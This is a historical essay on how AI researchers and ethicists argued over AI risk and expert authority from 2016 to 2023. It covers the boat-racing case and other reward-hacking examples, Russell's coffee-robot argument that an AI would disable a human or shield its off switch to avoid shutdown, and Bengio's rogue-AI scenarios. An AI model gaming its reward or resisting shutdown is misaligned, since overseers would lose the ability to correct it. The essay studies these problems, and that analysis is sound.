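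One of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is side effects. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot should leave alone. A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the room. The simplest version penalises any difference from the room's starting state, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot will then also try to stop people from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying something heavy.

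Another problem is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot that earns points when it sees no mess can close its eyes. If the designer rewards bleach use because clean offices use a lot of bleach, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Real systems had already done this kind of thing. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. Later in 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The boat stopped racing and went in circles, hitting the same targets again and again.

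Amodei and colleagues suggested several defences and admitted that each was partial. Designers could cap the reward, but a cap does not stop a robot from closing its eyes. They could also add a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and shut the system down if it exploited it, but a capable enough system might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not discuss extinction. It described AI as likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial and cautioned that talk of superintelligence could make discussion needlessly speculative. It listed MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own. But its technical sections kept part of the older argument, that a system whose reward comes from a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person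 to get it.

The paper gives some support to the third of Carlsmith's six premises, that it is hard to build systems which do only what their designers want. It does not address whether the resulting damage could grow until humanity lost control. That omission probably helped the paper, because researchers could work on reward hacking without holding any opinion about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The research thus gained an academic standing that the forecast of catastrophe lacked, though outsiders could easily confuse the two.

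Conferences made the same distinction. In the month the paper came out, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's two or three most important meetings, hosted a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. In 2019 another leading conference held one called Safe Machine Learning. Neither title mentioned superintelligence, so they were unlikely to put off people who thought that subject was silly.

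### The Asilomar principles, and who signed them

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had helped Alexander with his list of worried researchers, did ask the field about existential risk. It invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had met in 1975 to agree limits on genetic engineering. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drew up a list of principles from existing reports, revised it after surveying the guests, had small groups debate the wording, and kept only versions that at least 90% of participants supported.

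The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the 23 principles that at least 90% of conference attendees supported. Most concern matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The twenty-first calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". The 90% threshold favoured wording like this, which even someone who thought the expected impact was near zero could sign in good conscience.

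Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with the one that said nobody should assume an upper limit on what AI could do. But he disliked its hint that superhuman AI was coming soon, which he called a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill. Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, said one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or for personal gain. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. If AI turned out weaker than feared, he said, everyone would still be in great shape. That is true only if the preparations take little money or attention away from other problems, which was part of what Weld doubted.

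Gizmodo reported that nearly 2,300 people had endorsed the principles, 880 of them AI or robotics researchers. The institute later counted 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others. Both counts of researchers far exceeded the ten living researchers on Alexander's list, but the signers volunteered, so the totals do not measure what share of the field agreed. GeekWire opened its list of supporters with Musk and Hawking rather than AI researchers, followed by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. It also mentioned that Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015.

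### The "godfathers of AI"

On 27 March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave its 2018 Turing Award to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. ACM's headline called them the fathers of the deep learning revolution (ACM, 2019). Bloomberg News called them "godfathers" the same day in *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019). BGR's *The 'Godfathers Of AI' Just Won This Year's Turing Award* also used the word but omitted "Canadian", which removed any suggestion that the field had other founders.

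ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) reprinted the Turing Award citation, which honours breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Like a doctorate in machine learning, the award certifies skill at getting machines to learn. The nickname "godfather of AI" suggests a broader expertise that includes foreseeing what those machines will do to humanity.

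The "godfather" label also narrowed the choice for anyone looking for an expert in deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, both on Alexander's list, had worked on learning machines for many years, but neither was called a godfather. In 2019 none of the three winners was warning the public about extinction. Two of them worked for companies investing heavily in the technology, Hinton at Google and LeCun at Facebook. A layperson who deferred to the most decorated people in the field would have been reassured, and would have had to reverse that conclusion in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

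### Would a machine resist being switched off?

In the autumn of 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article in *Scientific American* telling readers not to fear the Terminator. They argued that intelligence does not entail a drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals, they wrote, and nobody needs to build it into a machine. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, a commenter objected that he had never answered the main opposing argument, and Stuart Russell joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

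Russell put his argument as a small mathematical problem. Imagine a robot that earns one point for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A human may switch it off before it finishes, with probability $p$. If the robot leaves the human alone, it earns $1-p$ points on average. If it has a button that disables the human, pressing it earns 1. Since

$$1 > 1-p \quad \text{for every } p > 0,$$

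the best plan is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. The robot needs no hatred and no survival instinct to reach that answer.

Zador asked why attacking a human would be the robot's best plan in the real world. He argued that people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves, which could lower the robot's chance of delivering the coffee. A robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he had described a particular problem and solved it correctly, and that a machine nobody can switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid.

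LeCun accepted the logic but thought it applied only in a world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them moronic goals. He listed several protections:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would put safeguards in the objective from the start.
- They would keep the ability to add more when something went wrong.
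- Even a superintelligent machine can be attacked physically, as a virus can kill a person without being clever.
- A machine built only to stop a rogue one would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

In the coffee problem, a safeguard is a penalty of $k$ points for disabling a human. Pressing the button then earns $1-k$, so the robot leaves the human alone whenever $k$ is larger than $p$. LeCun was therefore right that one extra term can reverse the result. But the term has to cover everything the robot might do to stay on, and a penalty for hurting people does not cover Zador's force field. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed with LeCun that nobody would want to build a machine without such values, but accepted that how to instil them was still an open research problem.

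Russell answered that people built such machines all the time, citing social media companies that had set their systems to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing so years earlier, and that engineers should work this way, changing the objective when a bad effect appears. Russell took the same fact as proof of his own point, because capable engineers had still given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people.

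The Facebook example could not settle the argument between Russell and LeCun, because it shows both that competent people choose bad objectives and that they can replace them. Facebook's engineers could do so because their system had no means of stopping them. A machine of the kind Russell described would have a reason to prevent people from changing its goal, since it would not fetch the coffee if given a new one. LeCun's plan to correct mistakes as they appeared therefore assumed the point in dispute, that the machine would permit the correction.

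Bengio, acting as a moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not, given the stakes. The dispute was therefore partly about acceptable risk, and a Turing Award gives nobody special standing on that question. Bengio himself took a middle position. He saw no reason to panic and thought it was not too early for research, but he worried that as systems became more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react. When LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, Bengio pointed out that the networks researchers already used to judge other networks tended to be biased.

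By the end LeCun had narrowed the disagreement. He thought everyone accepted that designers cannot predict all the consequences of an objective and must be able to update it. The remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. He thought this risk was small, and said that until someone had even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". That was a reasonable description of AI in 2019, but the argument, like Ng's, is about timing and becomes weaker as machines become more autonomous.

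The exchange was better than the competing lists of 2015 because each side answered the other's arguments. It still gave a layperson little help in choosing an authority. Two of the three godfathers took part and disagreed. LeCun said that the problems Russell described had nothing to do with AI as such and belonged to law, economics and the control of complex systems. If he was right, his expertise in neural networks did not qualify him to dismiss them.

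### AI ethics researchers bring their own evidence

Meanwhile a different group of researchers was studying harm that AI had already done. In the best-known early study, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the portraits by gender and skin type and counted the errors in each group.

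| Program | Error rate, all faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The overall figures showed only that the programs were right about nine times in ten. Within a year or so, all three companies had released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The comparison suggests that public criticism pushed the first three companies to improve.

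Anyone with the photographs could repeat the measurement, and the companies' response confirmed that the fault was real. Ethics researchers therefore had what Goldman calls a track record, while those warning about extinction had no comparable evidence.

They turned next to language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues, argued that ever larger models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from internet text too plentiful for anyone to check, and produced fluent sentences without grasping their meaning. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together according to how often they occur together. The warnings about bias and unchecked data rested on earlier studies. The phrase also became shorthand for the view that language models could not do much. The paper had not set out to show this, and GPT-4's result on the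 bar exam in 2023 made the view hard to hold.

The paper became famous before it was published. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team, and in late 2020 managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for staying and said that she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The dispute could not show whether the paper was correct, but it suggested that a company might restrict what its researchers published about its products. It also gave Gebru a reputation for independence that few people still employed by a company could match.

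### Why they rejected the focus on extinction

Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, had set out one reason in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a 2016 *New York Times* article. She wrote that the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from wealthy white men, for whom a machine that outranked humans might well be the greatest threat. People who already faced discrimination, she argued, had more pressing threats to worry about, such as software that advised judges or directed police patrols. On this view, time and money spent on a hypothetical disaster could have gone to helping people AI was already harming. Ethics researchers made the same case against the open letters of 2023.

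Critics' other objections concerned responsibility and evidence. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper written around 2020, compared the categories of Amodei and colleagues with real accidents. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Reporters concentrated on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crossing, but the human operator was also looking at a phone. Investigators found that Uber's managers could have checked recordings of how operators behaved but rarely did, and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". A theory of accidents based only on the machine's objective would leave out these failures of supervision.

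Raji and Dobbe also questioned the idea of a well-meaning designer whose machine departs from the plan. A system can do what its owner wants and still harm someone else, such as the poorly paid workers who label disturbing images for its training. They wanted the people affected to help decide what counts as safe, rather than a small group of developers and entrepreneurs alone. They thought researchers should derive safety problems from real cases and check them against more such cases.

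The two communities differed most over that last demand. Relying on past cases is good practice for cars and medical software, which fail often enough for people to learn from the failures. But a catastrophe that happens once and leaves nobody in control cannot appear in a collection of past cases, so this method would miss the danger even if it were real. Safety researchers therefore relied on arguments and toy examples, which ethics researchers had equally good reasons to distrust.

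Safety researchers mostly answered that they did not have to choose between safety and ethics. Amodei and colleagues had said in the introduction to their paper that they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy. Russell used some of the ethics researchers' cases to support his own argument. In the 2019 exchange he mentioned Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer whose photographs Google's software had labelled as gorillas in 2015. Russell said Google had told the program to minimise total errors, as if every mistake did equal harm. He thought the same fault, a badly chosen objective, would be catastrophic in a stronger machine.

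The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since it leaves out who was in the training photographs and who tested the product. Not all safety researchers thought the two kinds of work overlapped so much, either. Vael Gates, a Stanford researcher who wanted more people to study advanced AI, doubted that research on present-day fairness would carry over to much more capable systems. The two groups were also competing for students, funding and attention. Neither bias audits nor toy problems could answer the empirical question of whether concern for one problem reduced concern for the other.

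### What about 100 researchers said in 2022

In early 2022 Gates interviewed ordinary machine learning researchers to learn what they thought of the arguments about AI risk, and described the method in a talk at Stanford that June (Gates 2022). Gates emailed people with papers at the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the field's two largest conferences, and did not mention risk, so that the invitation would not attract only people who were already worried. The 97 interviews took place by video between 2 February and 4 March and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Five were with people whom others had recommended.

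After some general questions, Gates asked when AI would be able to do something like a chief executive's job. About three quarters said at some point that this would happen eventually, though many expected it to take more than 50 years. Gates then presented two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was Russell's point that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

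The researchers found the argument about designers' intentions easier to accept, partly because they had seen small versions of the problem in their own work. Of the 95 who responded to it, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. The off-switch argument also divided them, and Gates found them less willing to agree with it. LeCun and Rossi had raised many of the same objections in 2019: designers would not write such an objective, tests would catch the problem, or people would keep watch. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI, as Bengio had at Asilomar.

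About three quarters of the machine learning researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of "AI alignment", the usual name for the effort to make systems pursue the goals people intend. Many were still forming an opinion. A credential in machine learning was therefore weak evidence that its holder had considered the case for worrying about AI, let alone rejected it.

Gates often argued back during the interviews, and the questions varied with how receptive a person seemed. When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The interviews are therefore a good record of which objections came to mind, but a poor measure of what researchers thought before the call. Russia also invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and some researchers brought up the war when they talked about threats to humanity.

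Gates and the computer scientist Collin Burns ran a separate pilot, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, to find out which messengers researchers trusted. They gave eight essays and talks to 28 authors chosen at random from recent machine learning conferences, who rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Gates's own talk and an essay by Sam Bowman, who worked on language models, came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and by Russell. Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at a foundation that funded safety research. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see experiments, and complained about philosophy and speculation.

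This looks like a preference for people with the right credentials, except that Paul Christiano's talk came sixth of the eight, and he had also co-written *Concrete Problems*. The pilot could not separate the effect of who wrote a piece from the effect of its content, because participants knew who had written each piece and were given them in the same order. Some of the best-liked pieces also contained less about extinction than Carlsmith's and Cotra's, so the participants may have been rating how alarming a piece was as much as who had written it.

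## 2023: two deep learning pioneers change their minds

The machine learning researchers who rated essays on AI risk for Gates and Burns had asked to hear from people in their own field. In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers of AI", began to warn the public. Both had known the arguments for years, but each now thought that machines might outdo people much sooner than he had expected.

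### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar principles, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter described the companies as locked in an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems. Bengio signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

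The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the open letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signers saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. By 31 March, the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signers. It also admitted that people had maliciously added false names after the letter leaked early.

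Reporters still put the entrepreneurs first. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* listed business leaders ahead of AI researchers, and Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* later described the signers as Elon Musk and other well-known technology leaders, with few people from the leading AI companies. To a casual reader, the coverage resembled that of 2014, except that the signers now included a Turing Award winner.

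Bengio's reasons for signing were milder than that coverage might suggest. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that AI had since sped up unexpectedly. He said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He called it likely, however, that people would misuse such systems, above all to manipulate voters. He distanced himself from much of what others had written about existential risk, because far-off dangers are uncertain and people were already suffering from nearer ones. His position in April 2023 was still close to what he had said at Asilomar in 2017.

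### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton did not sign the letter. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had long thought that machines cleverer than people were far off. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him: "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away. Obviously ..."

Hinton had begun to change his mind before he resigned. In March, CBS News asked him how likely it was that AI would wipe out humanity, and he answered that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, a later profile, reports his new estimate that AI would become smarter than people in five to 20 years. He said it would be "hopeless" to try to keep control from such machines if they wanted it.

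Nearly every report mentioned Hinton's former job and his nickname. The Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) opened by calling alarm about AI a popular pastime, taken up by Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former diplomat Henry Kissinger, among others. It then said that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention. The article used famous outsiders to introduce a story about a computer scientist, whereas in 2014 a newspaper had put Stephen Hawking's name in the headline and given Russell's less prominence.

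Sara Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had left Google partly because he was 75, and that he did not think the company had done anything wrong. He revealed no secrets about its products, although many readers took him for a whistleblower. He thought it naive to expect AI development to stop, because companies and countries were competing and AI had uses in medicine. Leaving removed one reason to distrust him, since in Goldman's terms he no longer had an employer's interests to protect.

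### Hinton's argument about digital copies

For about 50 years Hinton had assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better. In the spring of 2023, while trying to design computers that used less energy, he came to suspect the opposite. At a panel that autumn, recorded in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, he called this an epiphany.

Hinton set out his reasoning in a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises. An ordinary computer keeps software separate from hardware, which wastes energy but lets the same program run identically on any number of machines. A computer that used the quirks of its own circuits, as a brain does, could run on far less power, but what it learned would be useless to any other machine and would be lost when its hardware failed. It could pass on its knowledge only slowly,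 by teaching a younger machine to imitate its answers.

Digital networks can skip the teaching. Suppose 1,000 copies of a network start with the same connection strengths $w$, and each reads different documents. Copy $i$ works out that it should change its strengths by $\Delta_i$. Every copy then adopts

$$w + \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\Delta_i$$

and all 1,000 are identical again, each having learned something from documents that only one of them read. This works because a given connection does the same job in every copy. No two brains match in that way. Hinton told the BBC, as Fortune (2023) reported, that it was as if 10,000 people each automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned.

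Bengio later gave the rate of human speech as about 39 bits per second. A network with a trillion connection strengths, stored at 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years to recite at that speed, while a fast data-centre link could copy it in under a minute. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because a good teacher doesn't recite connection strengths and a well-chosen sentence can convey a great deal. But the difference is so large that the machine would still be far faster after a generous correction.

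As a second reason, Hinton disputed researchers' earlier claim that brains learn from far fewer examples than networks do. At the panel he said they had been comparing a university student, who already knows a lot, with an untrained network. He said most of the difference disappears when the student and a trained large language model are given the same new task.

None of this shows that a machine would want anything. Hinton supported that step with the argument that control helps with almost any goal, which Russell had put to Yann LeCun in 2019 using the example of a coffee-fetching robot. Hinton's new idea, about how much digital systems could learn, made that argument more urgent but added no further reason to believe it.

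### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed for Bengio

Bengio published a fuller account of his reversal than Hinton did. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument but went on working as before. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably look quite different from existing systems, so nobody could yet design safeguards for it. Andrew Ng had given much the same reason in 2015.

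When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but over the next month or two he was more and more impressed. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. They still seemed weak at slow, deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2" abilities. Then GPT-4 came out and was visibly better at this too, although its design had probably not changed fundamentally. Its developers seemed to have used more computing power and more or better data.

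Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new way to train large networks, unknown to the public, that might supply the missing reasoning. He reasoned that if scale was closing part of the gap to human-level AI, and researchers like him were close to closing the rest, his earlier estimate of when it would arrive had to be wrong. He changed it to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

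That figure was less exact than it looks. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in June, Bengio had given the same range with 95% confidence, but for superhuman rather than human-level intelligence, and had described his earlier range as 20 to 100 years. Neither version was based on a calculation. The range runs from 2028 to 2043, so nobody can yet check whether it was right.

He also wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore harmful uses of his research, and that he had somehow looked the other way. He explained that it is painful to think one's life's work might be destructive, and that people in that position easily accept reassuring arguments. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, though he said he had never told anyone that. He read more widely about AI safety only in 2023, and concluded that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent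 controllable.

Goldman's test of agreement depends on how independently the two men reached their views. Bengio signed the pause letter a month before Hinton's resignation, and he based his new timeline on his own reaction to the chatbots and his own research. But he credited Hinton with explaining why human-level systems would soon become superhuman. Their views on timing are therefore at least partly independent, while their agreement on the advantage of digital copies should count as little more than one expert's opinion.

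### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but LeCun did not. Other signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the leading AI companies.

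The organisers advertised expertise more openly than anyone had in 2014. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) began with the words "Top AI Scientists Warn". It listed people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, the two most cited computer scientists, and three Turing Award winners. One of the three, Martin Hellman, won for work on cryptography. The signature list, in the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, labels each person either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure". Hassabis and Amodei are in the first group, and Altman and Bill Gates are in the second.

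In the *New York Times*, Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, led instead with the executives who had signed and remarked on their odd position, since they were racing to build a technology that they described as a grave risk. He mentioned the Turing Award winners a few paragraphs later. Depending on the coverage, readers could therefore take the same statement as scientific testimony or as a warning from businessmen.

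Dan Hendrycks, who directed the center, told Roose that he had kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about details could all sign it. It contained no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign alongside someone who put it at 50%. Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for people who had voiced their worries only in private. That description fits Eric Horvitz of Microsoft fairly well. Journalists had presented him as a leading sceptic in 2015, and he signed the statement as an AI scientist.

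The signatures were not independent. Roose reported that the center first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then circulated among the AI companies, where employees added their names. A junior researcher who signed below Hinton may have done so out of private conviction or because Hinton had signed. After the statement, nobody could plausibly argue, as some had in 2015, that the people who worried about extinction knew nothing about AI.

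### Which parts needed an expert

Hinton and Bengio made some claims that few outsiders could check and others on which their training gave them no advantage. The two kinds are fairly easy to separate in Bengio's May 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, because he numbered his assumptions and conclusions. The table sorts the main claims both men made that year.

| Claim | What it takes to judge it |
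|---|---|
| Identical digital copies can pool what they learn | Technical knowledge; developers already trained large networks this way |
| Language models had begun to reason without any basic change of design | Mostly technical knowledge, though anyone could try the chatbots |
| Human-level AI is five to 20 years away | Technical knowledge, together with guesses about money, chips and future discoveries |
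| A system with almost any goal gains from having more control | General reasoning, open to anyone |
| Somebody will give a powerful system a destructive goal | Knowledge of crime, war and politics |
| Existing defences will not stop it | Knowledge of computer security, public health and the military |

The two men had the most authority on the first two claims and almost none on the last two. Bengio's catastrophe scenario with the fewest assumptions involved a person who wanted to kill a great many people and got hold of a capable system, and a criminologist would have as much to say about that as a computer scientist.

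Bengio accepted this. In his June FAQ he asked readers to estimate four probabilities and wrote that doing so required background in several fields. Within ten years, would people know how to build superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford ($P_A$)? If so, would somebody deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic ($P_B$), or give it instructions that made it autonomous and dangerously misaligned ($P_C$)? And if either happened, would existing defences protect humanity ($P_D$)? The chance of catastrophe is then roughly

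$$P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr) \times (1-P_D)$$

With example values of 50%, 90%, 50% and 80%, the result is 9.5%. If researchers made great progress on keeping AI to its intended goals, so that $P_C$ fell from 50% to 10%, the result would fall only to 9.1%, because somebody would probably misuse the system anyway. If $P_C$ stayed at 50% but existing defences were 95% likely to work instead of 80%, the result would fall to 2.4%. With these figures, the result depends a good deal on whether existing defences would work, which a lifetime of work on neural networks does not help to judge.

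### LeCun, Ng and Bengio's colleagues disagree

LeCun had the same credentials as Hinton and Bengio and was not persuaded. He thought that chatbots were the wrong kind of machine to be afraid of. They write one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and in 2023 he argued in talks that this made them unreliable in a way that no amount of scale would cure. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability

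$$(1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an answer with no errors is 37% at 100 tokens and less than 1% at 500. LeCun added that such systems had no lasting memory, could not really plan and had learned about the physical world only from text. Superhuman machines, in his view, would need a design that did not exist yet.

LeCun's formula holds only if errors are independent and the system can never correct one. From 2024, companies trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The models often caught their own mistakes along the way, and longer reasoning tended to produce better answers, the opposite of what the formula predicted.

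LeCun's broader claim, that today's designs lack something essential, does not depend on the formula. Bengio partly agreed, writing in June that "we are missing fundamental pieces". He thought researchers might find them within a few years, and LeCun was looking for them. If current systems are safe because of what they cannot do, that safety will last only until somebody finds the missing pieces. LeCun gave the same answer about machines that have those pieces as he had in his 2019 exchange with Russell. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* describes him as seeing the risk as essentially a solvable engineering problem.

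Hinton, Bengio and LeCun may have disagreed less about when human-level AI would arrive than the headlines implied. In his July testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) said that all three Turing Award winners had revised their estimates. The public debate between Bengio and LeCun in Toronto that June was about whether AI research posed an existential threat. Bengio's partner was Max Tegmark, one of the physicists who had signed the *Independent* article with Hawking in 2014.

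In early June, however, Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), a letter to his newsletter's readers, that he respected Hinton and Bengio but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He accepted other dangers, including bias, lost jobs and concentrated power. He compared the new fears with old panics about novels and lifts, and with earlier warnings from Musk, Gates and Hawking, but granted that this time prominent scientists were joining in. He said he felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, and asked readers to suggest people who could explain the danger to him.

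In 2015 Ng had said that the danger was too distant to work on. Now he was asking how it would happen at all, which is a better question, because a warning without a mechanism is hard to assess. Bengio had offered several mechanisms. A murderous person might ask an AI to design a weapon, or a system told to fix the climate might decide that people were the obstacle and release a virus. Each story is easy to criticize, and each is less likely than the general claim it illustrates, since a catastrophe could happen in many other ways. People who worry about AI add that nobody can foresee exactly how a cleverer opponent will win, just as a beginner can't predict which move a chess champion will beat him with. We know the champion is better because we have seen champions beat beginners, but the comparison assumes that AI is already that much better than people, which is part of what Ng wanted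 somebody to show him.

Some of the most detailed opposition came from Mila, Bengio's own institute. Richards and two other Mila researchers wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* with Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They did not call extinction impossible, but they argued that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only after people had automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, which would take a long time and leave chances to stop and reconsider at every stage. Until then, they wrote, making extinction a global priority would divert government attention from surveillance, disinformation and other harms already happening.

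Hinton had in effect answered the first part in May, when he said that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". A system that needs people today has a reason to wait, and may also have a reason to help automate their work. Chances to intervene protect people only if they notice the danger and are willing to stop something profitable. Richards and colleagues had a stronger case on priorities. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and a sentence that puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war implies that some other issue should get lower priority.

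Most of the essay by Hinton's critics is about ecology, supply chains and politics. They too were AI researchers reasoning outside their speciality, so readers who discount Hinton's views on the fate of humanity for that reason should discount theirs as well.

### "Who counts as an expert"

AI ethics researchers' objections to the spring's letters went beyond the old complaint about distraction. A *Nature* editorial quoted Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI. She said that technology leaders who wrote such letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". *Nature* agreed that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate, and added that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to build one, which suited the companies.

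Others asked why people listened to Hinton when they had not listened to Timnit Gebru. She had lost her position at Google in 2020 in the dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper, and Google had fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell the following year. The Daily Dot collected complaints that newspapers were celebrating a man for speaking up as he left Google, when women had risked their jobs to do so. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, told Fast Company that Hinton's interviews were a "redemption tour" and that she had seen no solidarity from him when Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks.

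The pause letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper in its first footnote. Within days, Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors objected that the letter ignored present harms, which they attributed to companies' choices rather than to imaginary minds.

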